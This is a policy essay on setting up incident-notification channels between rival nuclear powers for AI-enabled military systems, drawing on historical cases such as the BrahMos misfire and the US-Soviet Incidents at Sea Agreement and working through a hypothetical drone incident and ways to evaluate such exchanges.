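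Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe the notice would have reached the right people if it had gone through Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. This is plausible because the centre is in the defence ministry, but its staff would still have had to notice that the rocket was unusual. Norway could have said so in the letter and asked the radar command to acknowledge it. It could also have sent a reminder on the day of the launch, because a crew can't stay ready for one rocket through 27 mornings. The Jamestown Foundation reported that when Norway announced and launched another research rocket in January 1999, Russia detected it with its sensors and confirmed that it was harmless.

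### A missile that nobody explained

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. After crossing the border, it flew 124 km in a little over three minutes, according to Firstpost's *Missile malfunction*, and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. India and Pakistan have a hotline between the officers who direct their military operations, and in 2021 they had promised to use it for "any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding". Pakistan says India did not use it to report the launch, and the Deccan Herald noted that India has not disputed this.

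Pakistani officials complained that India stayed silent for more than 24 hours. In its first public statement, on 11 March, India blamed a technical malfunction. In August an Indian inquiry found instead that three officers had not followed standard procedures (Kadidal, 2022), and the air force dismissed them.

India could not have warned Pakistan before the missile came down, but it could have called in the next few minutes to say that no more were coming. The Stimson Center attributes the peaceful outcome partly to the cold but calm relations between the two countries at the time. A ceasefire was holding, and Pakistan's military was convinced that the missile was unarmed. If the accident had happened during the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan would have had much less reason to wait before responding.

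As of March 2024, India and Pakistan still had no agreement to announce cruise missile tests. Their 2005 agreement covers only ballistic missiles, which both regard as nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center explains that India does not want to include its cruise missiles because this would suggest that they might carry nuclear warheads. Limiting an AI channel to "nuclear" systems could cause the same problem, since a government might keep quiet about a drone to avoid implying that the drone had a nuclear role.

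### The joint centre that never opened

In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers would have sat side by side and watched data on missile launches from both countries' warning systems. If one country's system had raised an alarm, its officers could have asked their counterparts what the other country's system showed.

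Russia and the United States had already tried the idea around New Year 2000, when Russian officers joined Americans at a base in Colorado in case the date change made the warning computers fail. The permanent centre never opened. Disputes over taxes on American equipment and over who would pay for accidents delayed it, and relations then worsened.

An AI channel is more likely to survive if it can start with existing staff and buildings. A joint centre would be less useful today if both countries' software had already filtered the data on its screens, because the officers would be comparing two programs' conclusions. They would also need access to some of the sensor data.

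### What to report, and how soon

A good model for defining an incident is the US-Soviet *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). Each government must immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Because the duty to notify depends on the danger, neither government has to find the cause before reporting an incident.

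An AI channel should work in the same way. It should cover any unexpected behaviour by a military system that the rival could observe and mistake for an attack. If it covered only incidents caused by AI, operators would have to investigate before reporting anything, and the Indian inquiry took more than five months.

Such a rule also limits what a government gives away, because the rival would probably see the event anyway. It keeps the number of messages manageable too. Suppose a navy has 300 uncrewed craft, and each loses contact or leaves its route once a month. That is about ten events a day. If 1 in 100 happens close to the rival's forces, the navy has to send about three urgent messages a month, which is often enough to keep the officers in practice.

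| Level | Example | First message |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | An uncrewed craft is out of control near the rival's forces, or a false alarm has put forces on visible alert | Within 5 minutes of noticing |
| Same day | An autonomous system has broken announced rules of behaviour, but nobody is in danger | Within 24 hours |
| Routine | Engineers have repaired a fault behind an earlier incident | Once a month |

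Five minutes is enough only if officers can fill in a form that both governments have translated in advance. They should leave the cause blank unless they know it, because India's mistaken first explanation gave Pakistan a reason to doubt the next one. The sender should also have to say when the next message will come and send it on time, even if there is no news.

### Who runs the line

Civilian operators may be able to keep working when a government suspends military contacts, as China has often done, but military operators are closer to the staff who monitor for attacks. The 1995 notice went to diplomats and apparently got no further, so an AI channel needs someone in the warning centre who receives every urgent message directly. The two sides do not have to choose the same ministry, as the American and Russian centres show.

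China would find it hardest to let junior officers answer messages. Gottemoeller and Zhukov note that its government is not used to routine communication without constant supervision by leaders. They hope that regular, predictable notices would make the government more comfortable with it, and point out that China already exchanges missile launch notices with Russia.

Freeman and McFarland relay the risk researcher Christian Ruhl's suggestion of a text line that lets the recipient confirm a message has arrived without formally replying. A Chinese officer could press one button, approved by leaders in advance, to let the American side know that someone had read the message. But the recipient might confirm a message and still not act on it. In 2016 a Chinese ship that had seized an American underwater drone acknowledged radio requests to return it and then ignored them.

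### Proving who sent the message

AI can now imitate a general's voice or face, so a telephone or video call is weaker proof of identity than it was when the United States and China set up their line. The 2015 rules recommend considering an unsecured line if the encrypted one is unavailable. A forger could exploit this, especially one able to disable the encrypted line first.

The older channels exchanged encryption keys through embassies, which still works against forged messages because a forger who could imitate any official would still need the keys. The American embassy in Moscow delivered the hotline's encryption tapes to the Soviet terminal, according to the Crypto Museum, a website about cipher machines. The 1987 agreement also used embassies to exchange keys.

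Embassies could also exchange sealed lists of single-use, six-digit codes to authenticate emergency calls on an ordinary telephone. An impostor would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the right code. Each end should have a person on duty, because an automated system could confirm a message that nobody has read.

Shoker and colleagues' workshop proposed content provenance, which attaches a record of origin to a video or document. This could help the public recognise a genuine speech by a president, but it is less useful on an incident line, where the keys already identify the sender.

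### Guarding against deception

A correct code shows who sent a message, but the sender may be lying, so the message should include facts the recipient can check, such as the craft's position and what it will do next. The sender can also make an offer that would harm its own interests if the message were false. Under the 1971 agreement, a country whose nuclear weapon is involved in an accident must try to make it harmless or destroy it. In an AI incident, the owner could offer to let the rival disable the craft, which an attacker would usually be reluctant to offer.

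No message should ask the recipient to switch off its defences or stop tracking anything. A sender that makes such a request deserves suspicion.

The recipient could misuse the channel too, by asking questions that have more to do with spying than with the emergency. After the BrahMos accident, Pakistan demanded a joint investigation and details of India's safeguards against unauthorised launches. These demands were reasonable, but India could not have met them in ten minutes and may not have wanted to meet them at all. Governments should agree in advance which questions need an immediate answer (whether the craft is armed, whether anyone controls it, whether more are coming) and which can wait for a written report.

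The recipient should have only a few duties, and believing the message should not be one of them. It should confirm within two minutes that the message has arrived, and pass it to the warning centre and the commander on the spot. If it raises its own alert level, it should explain why.

### An invented incident, minute by minute

Country A has an uncrewed survey vessel that can follow sonar contacts by itself. Country B's missile submarines pass through a nearby strait on their way to patrol. Country B's warning software combines reports from many sensors and gives B's officers an alert level from 1 to 5. The countries have an incident channel of the kind described above.

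| Time | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | The vessel loses its satellite link. It should turn for home, but follows a sonar contact towards the strait. | Operators ignore it because the link often fails. |
| 03:04 | A's operators see that it has left its route and tell the watch officer. | They look for the cause before telling anyone. |
| 03:06 | B's seabed sensors detect the vessel. B has also just lost data from a warning satellite, and its software raises the alert level from 1 to 3. | Officers assume that A is behind both events. |
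| 03:09 | A sends its first message. | An admiral has to approve it and is asleep. |
| 03:11 | B confirms that the message has arrived. | The officer waits for permission. |
| 03:15 | The message reaches B's warning centre and naval command. | It stops at the foreign ministry. |
| 03:19 | B sends questions. | The wording reveals where a submarine is. |
| 03:26 | A answers. | A guesses at a cause and is wrong. |
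| 03:30 | A reports that it still has no contact and allows B to disable the vessel. | A delays because B could study the wreck. |
| 03:45 | The vessel's safety timer stops its engine. | The timer has failed too. |
| 04:10 | B lowers its alert level and tells A. | B's forces stay on alert, and A responds in kind. |

A's first message is short enough for the officer to complete in a few minutes:

| Field | Entry |
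|---|---|
| Type | Urgent: uncrewed vessel out of control |
| Location | Position, course and speed at 03:04 |
| Weapons | None |
| Expected behaviour | Engine should stop at 03:45 |
| Other forces | No other vessel of ours is heading there |
| Cause | Unknown |
| Request | Confirm receipt and inform your navy and warning centre |
| Next message | By 03:30 |

B wants to know whether A can stop the vessel, why the vessel turned towards the strait, and whether A has interfered with the satellite. A can honestly answer the first question by saying that it has no control over the vessel, but that the timer should stop the engine at 03:45.

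The reason for the turn is more sensitive, because A's engineers suspect that the vessel detected a submarine. Saying so would tell B that A's sonar can detect B's submarines, so A replies only that it is still investigating. B also has to be careful, because asking A to keep the vessel away from a particular spot would reveal where the submarine was. B should instead ask A to keep all its craft out of the entire strait.

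Asking about the satellite would show A that B's warning system has a gap. B can instead ask whether A is doing anything that might affect B's warning systems. A denial would prove little, but if A happens to be jamming signals in a nearby exercise, the question gives it a chance to stop.

Meanwhile, B's officers look at the sensor data themselves and run the warning software again with the vessel removed from its inputs. If the alert level drops to 1, the vessel explains the rise. If it stays at 3, something else is keeping it there, and A's message should not reassure them about that. They can run this test only if the software lets them remove one input and see what changes, which B would have to require when it buys the system.

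The engine stops at 03:45, as A predicted. This makes A's account more likely to be true, though an attacker could have programmed the vessel to do the same. An attacker might also sacrifice a cheap vessel to draw B's attention away from somewhere else, so B keeps watching its other sensors until the satellite is working again.

The most dangerous failure would come from B's precautions. Suppose B orders more submarines to sea at 03:20 and A's satellites detect this. A's warning software could then raise A's alert level, and B would detect that in turn. B can interrupt this cycle by telling A that it is moving the submarines because of the vessel and is not preparing an attack, much as Armitage did in 2001.

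B might also not answer. If A has no confirmation by 03:15, it should try the military telephone line and B's embassy, then warn ships in the area by radio. The vessel could switch on two red lights, one above the other, which sailors everywhere recognise as the signal for a ship not under command. B's captain on the spot could see the lights even if nobody in B's capital had read the message.

A should send a written account within 30 days and correct anything it got wrong that night. The governments need to settle in advance who keeps a disabled vessel. If A expects B to take the vessel's software apart, A's officers will hesitate to let B disable it at 03:30, when permission would help most.

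A and B could rehearse the case every year at three in the morning, with the officers who would be on duty and without telling them the exact date. The exercise should include at least one question that nobody wants to answer, because Chinese staff answered American test calls and holiday greetings for years without the hotline becoming any more useful in a crisis.

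## Judging whether the exchange makes war less likely

Two governments could run an incident channel for 20 years, answer every drill on time and still not know whether it had made nuclear war less likely. Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so officials cannot compare the number of wars before and after an exchange began. Suppose the chance of war without the exchange is 1% a year, and an official thinks it equally likely that the exchange halves this chance or has no effect. The probability of 20 peaceful years is 90% if the exchange works and 82% if it has no effect. After 20 peaceful years, the official's confidence that it works should rise only from 50% to about 53%.

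Comparing rivals that exchange information with rivals that do not is also misleading, because governments may start an exchange when their relations are already improving. Suppose relations are improving in 100 of 200 pairs of rivals. A crisis occurs in 10% of the improving pairs and 40% of the others, whether or not they exchange information. If 80 of the improving pairs and 20 of the others set up an exchange, crises will occur in 16% of the pairs with an exchange and 34% of those without. The exchange seems to halve the risk, although it has no effect. A statistical study has to compare pairs whose relations were similar before any exchange began.

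Officials can more easily count smaller events that might lead to war, such as collisions between warships. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, is a good test case because it was meant to reduce such events.

### The rules at sea

In the 1960s Soviet ships deliberately bumped American ones, and aircraft flew low over ships and practised attacks on them. After two collisions in the Sea of Japan in 1967, Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that American captains might be allowed to use weapons. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths, 2010) quotes the Soviet naval commander, Sergei Gorshkov, replying that it was "not hard to imagine" what might happen if ships started shooting whenever they collided. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes of an American aircraft carrier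 crashed, killing the bomber's crew.

The United States had proposed talks a month earlier, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate the text, according to the encyclopedia article *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, sets out the main rules:

- Ships keep far enough apart to avoid a collision, even when one is watching the other, and do not hinder a formation or a ship that is launching aircraft.
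- Ships and aircraft do not simulate attacks on the other side.
- Ships do not launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges.
- Aircraft do not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
- Ships within sight of each other use agreed signals.

Each navy also gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. The navies report incidents through their attachés in the two capitals and meet every year to review them (Federation of American Scientists, *Incidents at Sea*, 2009). The signals let captains communicate without a shared language. For example, "UY2" means that a ship is preparing for missile exercises, and "ZL3" means that it received a signal but did not understand it (*Incidents at Sea*).

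A 1973 protocol banned simulated attacks on merchant ships too. At American insistence, the agreement had no rules for encounters between submarines.

### The annual reviews

Before the first review in 1973, Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American delegation, told his team not to look for secrets and to accept that the Russians could be right. Winkler (2016) writes in *Trust Began with a Lie* that constructive exchanges at the meeting led to the protocol on merchant ships.

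The reviews continued when relations got much worse. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of eight violations around the USS Harlan County, a ship observing exercises in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing that year's review. A legal adviser argued that the Soviet Union could then claim a breach of the agreement, and that the review was the place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later but declined the more lavish social events (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

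Navy secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans had complained about particular kinds of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The US Navy had in turn changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Later that year, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese recovery operation. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment ended.

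In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships that were sailing through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. Admirals discussed the incident at the agreement's review four months later, and their recommendations led to a political settlement the following year. The agreement gave the two navies a way to deal with the cause of the confrontation, although it did not prevent the confrontation itself.

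### Why did incidents fall?

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement, citing a 2009 article by the retired admiral Eric McVadon. Pedrozo was arguing against a similar agreement with China, so he had little reason to exaggerate the success of the original. The fall is also too large to be luck. If incidents happened independently at an average of 100 a year, the count would nearly always be between 80 and 120.

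But the number of incidents also depends on how often the navies meet. If 1,000 encounters produced 100 incidents and 400 later encounters produced 40, the risk per encounter would not have changed. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, describes several benign years after 1972, before changes in American policy and strategy brought the two navies into more frequent contact. Fewer meetings may therefore explain part of the early fall in incidents.

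The fall in incidents has other possible explanations. U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* cites Winkler's view that the incidents of the 1960s came from the Soviet naval build-up and the American war in Vietnam, which together brought the two fleets close to each other. American involvement in Vietnam was ending when the agreement took effect. Griffiths notes that many Soviet captains had been inexperienced, and they may have improved with practice. New international collision rules cannot explain the early fall, because they came into force only in 1977.

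Better political relations are another possible explanation. In *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, Redden and Saunders (2012) identify three motives for the agreement: fear that an incident could escalate, the growing similarity of the two navies' surveillance operations, and the easing of tensions in the early 1970s known as détente. Any of these could have made captains more careful even without written rules.

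The events of the 1980s are better evidence for the agreement than the early numbers. Détente was over and the fleets were meeting more often, yet Winkler's dissertation finds that, with small exceptions, they still behaved correctly and professionally, and that contacts between the navies changed behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy did. Specific practices also stopped after a complaint, which is hard to attribute to a general improvement in relations. But much of this evidence comes from American officers who took part in the reviews and were proud of them.

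The excluded submarines could have provided a comparison. If underwater incidents had fallen as fast as those on the surface, détente would be the likelier cause of the decline. Both navies keep underwater incidents secret, so outsiders cannot make the comparison.

### Similar agreements with other results

The 1998 maritime safety agreement between the United States and China also provided for annual consultations, but it left out the signalling system (U.S. Naval Institute) and the detailed rules. Griffiths concludes that it apparently did nothing to prevent or resolve the fatal collision of 2001. Redden and Saunders argue that more rules would not have helped, because China deliberately harassed American surveillance ships and aircraft to make their missions riskier and more expensive. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had surveillance missions of its own to protect. Similarly, an AI exchange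 is more likely to work for accidents that both governments want to avoid than for risks that one of them creates on purpose.

Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed incidents-at-sea agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. War on the Rocks' *Crowded Skies and Turbulent Seas* counts about 2,900 reported encounters between NATO and Russian forces from 2013 to 2020, with the number rising over that period. The agreements were meant to make encounters safer, not to prevent them, so this rise does not show that they failed. Global Zero (2021) notes that governments use such incidents to signal intent or show force, so a higher count may reflect political decisions more than worse seamanship.

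Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) judge in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries to announce missile launches have been durable and successful. Their durability is an achievement, but governments also find it easy to keep an agreement that requires little of them.

### Crises that openness made worse

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera has written that "anything that makes the world more transparent will reduce the risk of war" (quoted in IGCC's *Defense Transparency* (2011)). Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord tested this idea in a 1999 article, which The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information* summarises. They examined seven crises between 1812 and 1969 in which neither side wanted war, four of which led to war. They found that openness often made the crisis worse, although its effect on the First World War was unclear.

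In 1967 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israel's public debate in detail. The press emphasised belligerent statements and divisions in public opinion, and Nasser concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis. He had so much information that he could find support for whatever he already believed. During the 1898 dispute between Britain and France over the Upper Nile, newspapers in both countries emphasised threats and downplayed conciliatory remarks. Leaders continued secret diplomatic exchanges, and France eventually backed down.

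Seven cases are too few to estimate how often openness does harm. Finel and Lord also looked only at crises, so they would have missed any dispute that openness stopped from becoming a crisis. The harm came mostly from unrestrained public debate, not from private messages between governments, and the 1898 case supports having a private channel. That case also suggests judging an AI exchange by whether officials can tell an authoritative message from the speeches, leaks and press reports around it.

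### Where information helped

Lindley (2006), in *Promoting Peace with Information*, studied five crises in the Concert of Europe, the forum the European powers used to manage crises after 1814, and four United Nations peacekeeping operations. He traced events in each case and rated the evidence for several possible effects of transparency. The table gives his ratings for one effect, reducing unwarranted fears.

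| Case | Rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Concert of Europe | Weak | Meetings mainly made threats and bargaining faster |
| Cyprus | Moderate to weak | Each side was often too suspicious to believe UN reports |
| Golan Heights | Moderate to weak | Israel and Syria already knew a lot about each other |
| Namibia | Moderate to strong | The UN countered rumours, and 96% of voters took part in the election |
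| Cambodia | Moderate to strong | UN radio reassured people that their votes were secret, and turnout was 90% |

Lindley concludes that information reduces fear only within a narrow range, where people have some unwarranted fears but are not so biased that they reject all new evidence. Information also works best where other sources are poor. Some Cambodians feared that the pencils in polling stations contained radio beacons, and the UN could easily show that this was false. But the Khmer Rouge, the armed group that boycotted the election, refused to believe UN reports that Vietnamese troops had left.

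The strongest results come from voters in poor countries who heard from an outside organisation, which is very different from two nuclear powers informing each other. The ratings are also one scholar's judgement. Still, they suggest that an exchange should concentrate on subjects that spies and satellites cannot cover well, such as the role of a rival's warning software, rather than on its missile silos.

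Information can also prevent war by frightening a government. In January 1815 Austria, Britain and France made a secret alliance against Russian and Prussian demands for territory. The British foreign secretary told the tsar about it the next day, and Russia made Prussia back down. Lindley finds that transparency sometimes raised tension before it helped to resolve a crisis. An official who judged a disclosure by the rival's alarm the next day could therefore mistake a useful warning for a harmful one.

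More information is not always better, even in successful talks. When Henry Kissinger mediated between Israel and Syria in the 1970s, he filtered and slowed the information each side received about the other's position. Lindley thinks this almost certainly helped to prevent a deadlock.

### Signs that an AI exchange is working

Officials should start measuring before the exchange begins so that they have something to compare the results with. They should also expect reported incidents to rise at first, simply because the two sides have started reporting them.

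| Sign | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Response time in drills | Time until a message reaches someone who can act on it, including the slowest case | Staff may answer tests promptly but wait for permission in a crisis |
| Share of known incidents reported | Compare the rival's reports with incidents that one's own sensors detected | The rival may report only what it expects others to have seen |
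| Correction of false beliefs | Record analysts' estimates before and after a disclosure, then check them against later evidence | Analysts may become surer of something false |
| Use during political disputes | Count messages and meetings while relations are bad | Meetings may continue without changing anyone's behaviour |
| Changes in deployments | See whether forces or alert levels change after a disclosure | They may change because of budgets, weather or unrelated orders |

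The share of incidents reported is especially easy to misread. Suppose Country A's sensors detect 20 incidents involving Country B's autonomous craft, and B reports 15 of them. A might conclude that B reports 75% of its incidents. But B may have had 80 more that A could not detect and reported only 15 of those, so the true share would be 30 out of 100, or 30%. A can get a better estimate by looking at incidents it detected secretly, because B would not know that A had seen them.

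Suppose state A's analysts put the chance that state B's warning software can order a launch by itself at 40%, then lower it to 10% after B explains its system. The exchange corrected a dangerous mistake if later intelligence confirms B's account, but it left A's analysts dangerously misled if B was lying. Officials who measured only how worried their analysts were would count the exchange as a success either way.

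Continued meetings can also give a false impression that an exchange is working. In June 2016 the American and Russian navies reaffirmed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at their annual meeting, after a year in which the United States had reported several aggressive Russian manoeuvres (Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016)). They met again in Moscow in May 2021 (U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021)), nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A more informative test, which Lehman used, is whether a practice stops after one side complains about it.

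To judge whether the exchange caused a change in deployments, officials can compare activities that it covers with similar ones that it does not. If B moves its drones away from A's submarines after a disclosure but keeps its crewed ships where they were, the disclosure is a plausible cause. If the ships leave too, B may just be saving fuel.

### Signs that it is failing or doing harm

A rival that reports only old or trivial faults, or stops reporting whenever it deploys a new system, may be using the exchange to look open. Or it may have understood the definition of an incident differently, so the first step is to ask about a specific case it left out.

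Propaganda is easier to recognise, such as when a government publishes a rival's admission of a fault to embarrass that rival, or cites the exchange as proof that its own AI is safe while reporting nothing. The American and Soviet navies kept the details of their reviews private to encourage frankness. If one side makes details of the AI exchange public, the other's reports will probably become vaguer.

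A more serious sign of harm is that the rival deploys AI faster after receiving warnings, as one of the formal models of competition predicts. To judge this, officials need to know how often the rival speeds up without a warning. If it accelerates a military AI programme in three of every ten six-month periods without warnings, then accelerations after three of ten warnings are no evidence of harm. Accelerations after eight of ten would be hard to explain as coincidence, but the warnings might not be the cause if the sender tends to issue them when both countries are making rapid progress.

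Dangerous behaviour can also shift to organisations that the agreement doesn't cover. Pedrozo writes that civilian agencies, not the Chinese navy, carried out most of the Chinese interference with American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009, and an agreement between navies would not have covered them. Similarly, armed forces that exchange information about AI risks could record fewer incidents because a coastguard or a contractor had taken over the riskiest systems.

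The harm may also occur at home. Critics of arms control have long warned that agreements make governments less vigilant, and Lindley considers this an open question. A government can at least check its own conduct by looking for cases where officials cited the rival's assurances to justify cancelling backup sensors, shortening human checks or reducing watch crews.

Closing the whole channel would be a poor response to most of these problems. The legal adviser's 1980 argument applies here too, since a government that cancels the meeting also loses the place to complain. It can instead stop sharing the type of information that the rival is misusing, such as test results, and keep the emergency messages.
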